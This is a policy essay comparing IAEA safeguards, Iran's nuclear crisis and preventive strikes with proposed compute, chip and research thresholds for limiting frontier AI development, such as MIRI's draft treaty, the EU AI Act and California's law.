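The first finding of a breach came after Iran admitted to nearly two decades of undeclared nuclear work. Russia and China abstained in 2005 but voted in 2006 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate, then passed several sanctions resolutions when Iran didn't.

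The second finding also concerned old activities. The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), deals mainly with uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The agency had concluded that three of these, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it to a place that nobody outside Iran knows. Since 2019 Iran had cleaned up sites and offered explanations that the agency did not find technically credible. The Board found that this lack of cooperation was non-compliance. In a separate paragraph it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had occurred.

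The day before Israel began bombing Iran, the Board found the country in breach only over missing equipment from twenty years earlier. Governments were far more afraid of Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the Board noted the director general's serious concern about it. But Iran had declared that uranium and inspectors were measuring it, so it broke no safeguards rule and governments had no formal case on it under the procedure.

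In its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA Board recalled the non-compliance finding it had made a year earlier. The Arms Control Association instead dates the finding to June 2026. The Board also made a new complaint that Iran had kept inspectors from verifying its declared material for a year. Of the Board's 35 members, 34 took part in the vote because one had fallen behind on its dues, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

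Three months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany asked the Board to report Iran. In their statement, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they reminded members that reporting was mandatory and that the Board had put it off at successive meetings since June 2025 to give Iran time to change course. The resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China said that the decision "lacks a legal basis".

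The referral came just over four months after the finding in 2005–06 and almost fifteen months after it in 2025–26. The longer delay may not have mattered much, since the Council was unlikely to act anyway. According to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the 2026 referral imposes no new sanctions by itself, and Russia and China could veto any that followed.

### How UN sanctions returned in 2025

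By then the earlier UN sanctions were already back, through a procedure that didn't involve the IAEA's Board. The Security Council had lifted them when it endorsed the 2015 deal, but included a mechanism called *snapback*. Any party to the deal could complain that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Permanent members, which can normally veto sanctions, could instead veto the resolution to keep these ones lifted.

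Britain, France and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the mechanism was due to expire. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. In a statement reproduced as Iran Watch's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), the Western governments counted six restored resolutions, which again legally require Iran to suspend enrichment.

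Snapback worked as its designers intended, unlike most of the 2015 deal. It was a trigger in the strict sense, because its designers had agreed on the consequence ten years in advance and it followed without a new agreement. But Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions legally returned. The Council can restore a resolution over their objections, but it depends on them to enforce it in their own ports and banks.

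### Losing track of the uranium

Inspectors measure a container of uranium, seal it and put a camera on it. After that, an unbroken seal and a complete recording show that the contents haven't changed, so inspectors don't remeasure all of a country's uranium on every visit. If this continuity of knowledge is lost, they have to find and measure everything again.

The IAEA's monitoring of Iran's uranium was interrupted on 13 June 2025, when the bombing began. According to the agency's September 2025 report, inspectors stopped work with Iran's agreement and left the country by the end of the month for their own safety. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister wrote that the country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and the IAEA's director general replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with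 the agency. On 30 July, after the one-month deadline for checking highly enriched uranium had passed, the agency wrote to Iran that the check was overdue.

In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and Iran promised a report on the bombed plants and their material. Iran never delivered the report, and it cancelled the agreement after the Board's resolution that November. By June 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's "size, composition or whereabouts", according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

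Even if Iran cooperated, it would now be hard to account for all of its enriched uranium. If inspectors returned, dug out the tunnels and found 90% of the uranium enriched to 60%, about 44 kg would still be missing, slightly more than one significant quantity. It might be under rubble, spilled from a burst container or in a workshop somewhere, and the measurements alone wouldn't show which.

The record for centrifuges is worse. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) has concluded that "it will not be possible to restore" its knowledge of how many centrifuges and key parts Iran has made. Inspectors have a reliable total for uranium as of the day the bombing started, but they have none for centrifuges built without monitoring.

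### Iran's case for refusing access

In November 2026 the director general told the Board that the previous quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, had argued in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Iran also told the agency in November that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to a confidential IAEA report described in Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

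The four Western governments replied that, according to the director general, no technical reason currently prevents access and inspectors have long been ready to return. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, partly undercut his own ambassador in September by offering to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. If such an agreement would make the sites accessible, rubble is not the main obstacle to inspecting them.

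The security objection is stronger. A government that reports where its uranium is, or leads inspectors to it, risks telling its enemies where to bomb. This fear is reasonable, since both countries that attacked Iran in June 2025 did so again in 2026. The objection applies to the written report that Iran owes as well as to visits.

Iran's foreign ministry argues that the attacks caused everything the Board calls non-compliance. That can't be true of the 2025 finding, which the Board made the day before the attacks began and which concerned questions Iran had been failing to answer since 2019. The argument is stronger against the complaint added in June 2026. Paragraph 19 applies when the agency can't verify that nuclear material hasn't been diverted, no matter whose fault that is. The negotiators of the 1970s were thinking of a state that shuts inspectors out, but their wording also covers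 a state whose plants other countries have bombed. The United States, which had done some of the bombing, was one of the governments that proposed the 2026 resolutions.

### Evidence from inspectors, consequences from governments

The technical side of this procedure has a decent record. In North Korea, a permanent staff with its own laboratories caught a false declaration within months. In Iran, the staff kept asking about the same uranium particles for six years, regardless of who was US president. The director general's reports also separate what inspectors measured from what they suspect, so a government that distrusts the United States can still use them.

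The consequences depended more on relations among the Security Council's permanent members than on the evidence. In 2006 Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Council and then voted for sanctions. In 2026 they opposed even reporting it, although the evidence was more worrying because inspectors had lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs. By then relations among the permanent members had collapsed, and the United States, which wanted Iran reported, had abandoned the 2015 deal and bombed the country.

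Leaving consequences to a political vote has some merit. A finding that inspectors are "not able to verify" is a weak basis for punishment, let alone war, and governments may know of reasons to wait. The Board's delays in 2025 and 2026 gave Iran several chances to cooperate and did little harm to anyone. The alternative is a penalty that no single country can veto, such as snapback, but snapback worked only because Russia and China had accepted it in 2015, when they still wanted the deal.

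A harder problem is that a state can respond to criticism by reducing what inspectors see. Iran removed the cameras in the same month that the Board censured it in 2022, and it cancelled the Cairo agreement after the Board censured it again in November 2025. Each step gave the Board better grounds for another resolution but left inspectors with less to report. The Board's strongest measure is referral to the Security Council, where Iran knew that Russia and China were likely to vote against action.

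## How well do precursors predict bombs, and what has force achieved?

A government that doesn't want to wait for the Security Council can bomb a rival's nuclear plants, and several have done so or threatened to. The case for bombing depends on how often countries with the precursors go on to build nuclear weapons, and on whether attacking the plants makes that less likely.

### Thirty-one countries with plants, ten with bombs

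Political scientists call the ability to build nuclear weapons *nuclear latency*. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, measured it by listing every enrichment and reprocessing plant, down to laboratory scale, that they could document for the years 1939 to 2012. They found 241 plants in 31 countries.

| Countries that had a plant | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired nuclear weapons | 10 | 32% |
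| Had a plant with a military purpose but never acquired weapons | 12 | 39% |
| Had only plants with no known military purpose | 9 | 29% |

These plants are very useful for deciding which countries to inspect. Every country that has built a bomb had one, so inspectors can concentrate on about 30 countries out of more than 190. The plants are much less useful for predicting whether a country will build a bomb. Only about one in three countries with such a plant went on to get the bomb, and many plants ran for decades, so the chance in any given year was far lower.

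The one-in-three figure also mixes countries that never wanted a bomb with countries that others stopped from building one. Iraq's programme ended after it lost a war, and American pressure stopped South Korea's and Taiwan's. A warning that leads to successful prevention looks like a false alarm afterwards. If outsiders had not intervened, the number of nuclear-armed states might have been well above ten, but the data aren't enough to estimate how far above.

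Secrecy is a better sign of intent than ability is. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret, and Fuhrmann and Tkach say all 21 arguably had weapons programmes. Carlson (2022) agrees that states seeking weapons have usually hidden their plants, but adds that a state could also build them openly as part of a civilian fuel industry and decide later whether to seek weapons.

Looser measures of latency do worse. One older index relied on indirect signs, such as having run a research reactor, and so gave its top score for 2001 to Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela, none of which could make fissile material. Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, criticises a 2005 Greenpeace claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months. Even in 1987, the peak year, only 22 countries were operating a plant that could make fissile material.

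### Why Japan has no bomb

The ability to make bomb material is weak evidence of intent to build a bomb. Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s, and it also enriches uranium. It keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities, while Iran's 60% uranium in June 2025 came to about ten. Yet Japan has caused less alarm than Iran.

Japan has strong reasons not to build a bomb. The United States has promised to defend it, the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki makes nuclear weapons deeply unpopular, and breaking the NPT would endanger its imports of reactor fuel. It also had a civilian reason to build the plants, because it has almost no uranium and wanted to reuse its spent fuel. Other countries now have a similar motive. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment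 capacity and that an American ban on Russian enriched uranium takes full effect in 2028. Some governments are therefore considering their own enrichment plants to protect against shortages.

Fuhrmann and Tkach raise the possibility that Japan developed its plants partly to keep open the option of building a bomb. Political scientists call this *hedging*. A hedging government has not decided to build a bomb and may never do so, but its plants look just like those of a government that only wants fuel.

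Hedging may even make a country safer. Fuhrmann and Tkach took pairs of countries in each year from 1945 to 2000 and estimated the chance that one would start a military dispute with the other. The chance was almost 40% lower if the potential target had an enrichment or reprocessing plant but no bomb. They call the evidence preliminary, and it is only a correlation. Countries with such plants may be safer for other reasons, such as powerful allies. But if the effect is real, a government could want the precursor even if it didn't plan to build a bomb.

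Inferring that a country intends to build a bomb therefore takes more than evidence that it could. Further evidence might include hidden sites, work on weapon parts, or fuel that no reactor in the country needs. Iran's 60% uranium was suspicious because its reactors didn't need it, a suspicion that Japan's plutonium mostly doesn't raise. A government's assurances don't settle the question either. In Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says of Iran's promise not to build a weapon that "intentions are not enough."

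### Osirak, 1981

*Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of cases in which governments attacked nuclear plants or considered doing so, finds that such attacks are relatively rare. A statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000 by Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack another country's nuclear plants, or seriously consider it, when they had fought that country before, when its regime was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Given these factors, a plant in Iraq is more likely to be attacked than the same plant in Japan.

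Iraq bought a research reactor from France in 1976 and began building it near Baghdad. The reactor, Osirak, was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq said it was for science. Israel's government was convinced it was for a secret weapons programme. According to the thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israel first tried to delay the project through diplomatic pressure. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981.

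Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could cause a meltdown. The construction schedule therefore set the deadline, rather than an estimate of when Iraq could have a bomb. This happens easily with precursors, because the best time to destroy one may come long before anyone knows what it is for.

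The political scientist Dan Reiter, whose work the blog Duck of Minerva discusses, disputes the common view that the strike ended Iraq's nuclear ambitions. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if it had been caught trying. He also thinks the attack may have made Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, more determined to get a bomb.

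In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the history of Iraq's nuclear programme. She found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new programme was very inefficient, yet after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

The enrichment effort that Western intelligence missed before the 1991 Gulf War was part of this covert programme. Israel had destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and Iraq replaced it with plants they didn't know about.

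### Iraq, 2003

The 1991 war and the inspections after it ended that programme. Inspectors left in 1998, and in 2002 the US government argued that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies judged that October that Iraq was rebuilding it and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Much of the government's evidence consisted of precursors. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges, and documents seemed to show that it had sought uranium from Niger.

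Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and were able to check. In March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that the Niger documents were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

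The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that the country had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Well over 100,000 Iraqis died in the violence that followed the invasion.

Iraq's earlier deception made the suspicion reasonable in 2002, but it did not justify treating an ambiguous purchase as proof. Inspectors were in the country and had already examined the purchase, which took them about three months. Nobody claimed that Iraq could build a bomb from its own material in that time.

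### Syria, 2007

The evidence was much better in Syria. By 2007 Israeli intelligence had photographs from inside a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert. They showed a reactor much like the one North Korea used to make plutonium at Yongbyon. Syria had not declared the reactor, and there were no power lines to carry electricity away.

US intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, mainly because nobody had found a plant to separate the plutonium. President George W. Bush therefore declined to bomb it. Israel destroyed it on 6 September 2007 and said nothing publicly, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building.

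IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles that didn't match anything Syria had declared. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another.

Syria therefore looks like the best case for using force on early evidence. The reactor was secret and had no plausible civilian use, and Syria probably could not replace it without North Korean help. Even so, the IAEA took more than three and a half years to reach a conclusion, partly because the bombing and the clean-up had destroyed most of the evidence.

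### Israel's line on 20% uranium, 2012

On 27 September 2012 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not complete the stage of enriching uranium to 20%, which he expected it to do by the following summer. Analysts took this to mean that Iran must not accumulate about 240 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%. That amount contains about 32 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

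Unusually, Netanyahu had tied a threat of force to a measurable precursor in public and in advance. The IAEA was already reporting the stock every three months, so everyone could see how close Iran was to the line. Iran stayed below it by turning part of the gas into reactor fuel, then diluted or converted the rest under the interim deal of November 2013.

Iran may have had other reasons to hold back, including sanctions and the hope of a deal, so it isn't certain that the threat worked. The threat also covered only Iran's stock of 20% enriched uranium. While that stock stayed under the limit, Iran installed thousands more centrifuges and accumulated more low-enriched uranium, both of which shortened its breakout time. Netanyahu was more alarmed than his intelligence service. Mossad wrote in an October 2012 document, which journalists published in 2015, that Iran was not then doing the work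 needed to produce weapons.

Israel did not enforce the line later either. By 2022 Iran had more highly enriched uranium than Netanyahu's limit allowed and needed as little as a week to make a bomb's worth, but Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants until 2025.

### The strikes of June 2025

By then the precursor evidence was stronger than ever. Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for about ten bombs and was adding more each month. The dispute was over whether Iran had decided to build any. FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026) compares the president's claims with the official assessments.

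| Who | When | What they said about a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies | March 2025 | Iran was not building one, and its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003 |
| IAEA | 31 May 2025 | No credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared and structured weapons programme |
| Netanyahu | 13 June 2025 | Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have one within a year, perhaps within months |
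| President Trump | June 2025 | Iran was "very close" to having one |

The two official assessments also raised concerns. *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026) notes that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that no state without nuclear weapons had ever had such a stockpile. The IAEA was worried by former Iranian officials' repeated claims that their country had everything it needed to make a weapon.

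Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the claims differ. Murphy summarises the attackers' argument as being that Iran was getting too close to being *able* to produce a weapon, which can be true even if Iran had no plan to produce one. Netanyahu's claim about recent weapons work concerned what Iran was doing. Neither Israel nor the United States has published evidence that settles that claim, and Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) states that the strikes took place without evidence of weaponisation.

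The attackers then made large claims about the damage. The White House's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities Have Been Obliterated* (2025) quotes Israel's atomic energy commission, which judged that the strikes had set back Iran's ability to develop nuclear weapons "by many years" and that the setback could last indefinitely if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. That condition would be hard to meet, since most of the uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived.

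According to CNN, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said in a classified briefing that part of the reason was the depth of the storage tunnels at Isfahan. They were too deep for even the largest American bomb, so the attackers aimed at the entrances. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg of the uranium may lie at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy transport. US intelligence reportedly believes that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

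The strikes stopped the known enrichment. If Fordow had kept up its earlier rate of 34 kg a month, Iran would have made another 600 kg or so of uranium enriched to 60% by December 2026, enough for about 14 more bombs. But governments lost the inspections they had relied on to know how much enriched uranium Iran had.

### The war that began in February 2026

Eight months later, the precursor evidence was much weaker. Satellite images from January 2026 showed repairs at Natanz and Isfahan, which some experts interpreted as an effort to assess the damage. Work continued at Pickaxe, a deeply buried site near Natanz that nobody had bombed. The Arms Control Association found no sign that Iran was enriching again or digging out its 60% uranium.

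The talks were also still going on. On 26 February Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and not to accumulate enriched uranium. After the pause it wanted a programme that the Arms Control Association considered larger than Iran needed. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said the next day that a deal was within reach, and the two sides had scheduled technical talks for the following week. Trump said he was "not happy" with how Iran was negotiating. Israel and the United States attacked on 28 February.

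Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. A week earlier his envoy, Steve Witkoff, had said Iran was "probably a week away" from bomb-making material. That figure resembles the breakout time from before June 2025, but bombing had since destroyed most or all of Iran's known enrichment capacity. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, thought a few hidden centrifuges would need months. Goldston's estimate of 25 days for one group of advanced machines suggests enrichment could be faster, but Iran would first have had to recover the uranium.

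On 2 March Grossi said the IAEA saw no structured programme to make nuclear weapons. When CNN asked him whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, he answered "no".

American officials gave other reasons for the war, which changed over the first week (Fortune, 2026). One told reporters that Iran's nuclear ambitions were the ultimate threat but its conventional missiles were the short-term one. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that in a year or 18 months Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many missiles and drones that nobody could act against it. He also said that Israel was going to attack anyway and that Iran would then have hit American forces.

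Rubio's argument about immunity moves the precursor back another step, to missiles that could protect a nuclear programme. That programme could produce bomb material, which Iran could then make into a weapon. Each step is possible, but if any one of them were enough to justify war, a government could have justified it in almost any year since the 1990s.

It is hard to find a nuclear benefit from the war so far. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, Grossi said on 2 March that the attackers had not yet hit any nuclear facility, although they did later. In August Ynet reported that officials and experts thought the strikes had slowed the programme considerably without eliminating it.

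The war has done serious harm. AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US* reported in June that Iran had blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil and gas, since the war began. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz*, Gabbard had told Trump of this risk beforehand. She had also warned that killing Khamenei could empower a more radical regime.

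Khamenei died in the war, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. According to the American assessment of 2025, Khamenei had suspended the weapons programme and had not restarted it. Outsiders don't know whether his son will keep to that decision.

According to ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026), published on 5 December, the June agreement halted hostilities briefly but fell apart within weeks. The United States and Iran still trade strikes, though less often, as they compete for control of the strait. At a conference in Doha, Qatar's prime minister said that mediation sometimes reaches a stalemate, and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service said that a diplomatic settlement was the only way to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon.

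### Do strikes delay a programme or drive it underground?

Preventive attacks can both interrupt a nuclear programme and intensify it, as happened in Iraq after 1981. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, concludes that limited attacks may halt a programme for a time, but a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. It also warns that an attack can push the programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

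Kreps and Fuhrmann studied a wider set of cases in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), including attacks during ongoing wars. They found that bombing had delayed some programmes but was not reliable, and they doubted it would do much against Iran. Studies like these have few cases, and nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. Governments also tend to bomb the countries they already think most determined, which may make strikes look less effective than they are.

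The best argument for bombing is that even a temporary delay has value. France never rebuilt Osirak, and Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. Syria fell into civil war less than four years after Israel destroyed its reactor, and the Islamic State later controlled the area around the site. Nobody could have planned on either event, but delay allows more time for governments to fall or priorities to change before a state gets a bomb.

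Whether the delay is worth it depends heavily on what the state intended. Suppose a country has a one-in-three chance of deciding to build a bomb, and would have one after five years if it did. Over the next fifteen years, the expected time with a bomb is

1/3 × (15 − 5) = 3.3 years

Now suppose that an attack delays the bomb by three years but raises the chance that the country wants one to two in three:

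2/3 × (15 − 8) = 4.7 years

The attack has made things worse, and it would have to delay the bomb by five years to break even. But if the country was already certain to build one, the same attack would cut the expected time with a bomb from ten years to seven, because the country had no restraint for the attack to remove.

The numbers are invented, but they show why evidence of intent matters so much. Bombing works best against a government that has already decided to build a weapon, and precursors are poor evidence of that decision. Syria probably came closest to this case. Iraq in 1981 seems to have been closer to a government that had not yet decided, if Braut-Hegghammer is right that it had no weapons programme at the time.

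The result also depends on whether the state can replace what it lost. Syria relied on foreign help for a single reactor, while Iran builds its own centrifuges and has trained many people to run them. The Arms Control Association notes that strikes can't destroy this knowledge, or what Iran learned about weaponisation before 2003. An attacker might therefore have to strike again every few years.

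### Is it legal to bomb a precursor?

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept *preventive* force, used against a danger that might develop later.

Israel called the Osirak strike self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2002 the Bush administration argued that the old idea of an imminent attack had to be adapted to weapons of mass destruction, since waiting for certainty could mean waiting too long. But its formal legal case for invading Iraq relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions. The Council did not condemn the bombing of Syria's reactor,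 and Syria hardly pressed the matter.

The Trump administration described Iran as an imminent threat in 2026. The Arms Control Association rejects that claim and says the war with Iran violates international law. Trump also began the war without approval from Congress, which the association considers necessary.

Defenders of preventive force argue, with reason, that a state allowed to act only when an attack is imminent may have to wait until its enemy has a finished bomb, when acting is far more dangerous. But some governments would also see a threat in the plutonium Japan has held for nearly half a century, or in an Iraqi order for aluminium tubes. A general right to bomb precursors would make most countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants lawful targets for any government that distrusted them. States can avoid choosing between such a right and a dangerous wait by agreeing on limits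 and responses beforehand, or by persuading the Security Council to act, but neither helps much when the Council's permanent members disagree.

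## Which AI precursors have been proposed as triggers?

Anyone who wants to agree on AI limits in advance has to decide what to measure. Some proposals count chips or operations, some restrict research, some test what finished models can do, and the newest are meant to slow development without stopping it. Few contain a trigger in the strict sense of a stated measurement that leads to a stated halt.

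### Chips and training compute

One detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits apply to the total compute of a training run:

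| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Nothing |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers report all code and data beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Complete ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Complete ban |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. Frontier training would therefore stop on the day the treaty took effect, without any warning sign, and the thresholds would serve to detect whether anyone had started again. The draft includes one trigger that depends on a model's behaviour. The coalition's technical body could pause a permitted run if monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", but the draft leaves the details of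 that monitoring to an annex.

To enforce the compute limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and put every large group of them under monitoring. The cut-off is the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations a second, so the largest unmonitored cluster could do about 1.58 × 10^16. At full speed, a banned run would take

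10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years

At half speed, which is more realistic, it would take four. That should discourage anyone from secretly training a new model on one such cluster. Secret work on an existing model is a bigger problem, because the same cluster could pass the 10^23 limit in about five months.

AI chips correspond to an enrichment facility. Scher and colleagues measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, much as engineers measure the capacity of centrifuges in separative work per year. Training compute is the total work the chips have done, so a limit on it corresponds to the Iran deal's 3.67% cap on enrichment.

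The approval rule is stronger than anything in IAEA safeguards. IAEA inspectors can report a plant but can't forbid it to operate, whereas either an American or a Chinese inspector could stop a training run from starting. If the two governments could not agree, medium-sized runs would stop, much as deadlock in the Security Council restored the sanctions on Iran in 2025. But deadlock would loosen any thresholds that had been tightened in an emergency. The head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

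The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove intent, but a company that had miscounted its operations would initially face the same suspicion as a secret state project.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They chose a low ceiling because they think governments have to stop before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, controlling training wouldn't be enough, and governments would also have to control who runs it. This is a good argument for stopping early, but a low ceiling makes the treaty much harder to sign, since governments would give up more capable AI before seeing the danger. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree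 to a halt.

Another objection is that monitoring chips and researchers would give authoritarian governments new tools. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Only readers who already think superintelligence is close will find this persuasive.

### Compute thresholds in European and Californian law

Two compute thresholds already have legal force, but crossing either one does not trigger a halt. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

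California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

MIRI's ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the European duties and a hundredth of the Californian threshold. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but only after the model has been built.

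Both laws resemble the Zangger Committee's trigger list, which allows listed items to be sold subject to inspection. They also use compute roughly as the IAEA uses the 20% enrichment line, to separate models that need close attention from those that don't. A rough measure is good enough for this because misclassifying a harmless model leads only to some extra testing and paperwork. If crossing the line meant shutting down a billion-dollar project, developers would dispute how their compute was counted.

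### Research and training data

Limits on compute alone wouldn't work for long, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by about a factor of three a year in the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Their draft therefore restricts research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support such a restriction, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors and automated review of companies' code. The paper leaves open exactly which research governments should ban.

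Research is much harder to detect than a large training run. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The MIRI draft leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, so a lot of banned research could go on without breaking the chip rules. Scher considers such small clusters effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and finding out which ones will work takes more chips, which are easier to notice.

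Inspectors could also look for the results of banned research by reviewing the code for every training run on monitored chips. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done such research somewhere. IAEA inspectors use particle samples from enrichment plants in a similar way. The check would fail if a secret project kept both its research and its training on hidden chips.

Scher gives one example of a numerical rule meant to prevent models that could do AI research themselves. Because AI research consists largely of programming, an agreement might limit code to 5% of a model's training tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It might also require the finished model to score below some limit on tests of AI research.

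The 5% cap resembles an enrichment limit, since both restrict the share of a sensitive ingredient. But capping the share doesn't limit the total amount, a weakness that Hafstad tried to avoid in 1954 by pairing his percentage with a limit on total mass. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a 5% cap would have allowed 750 billion tokens of code, more than twice all the text that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The limit on test scores is meant to catch models that learn to do research anyway, but Scher notes that evaluators can't currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities.

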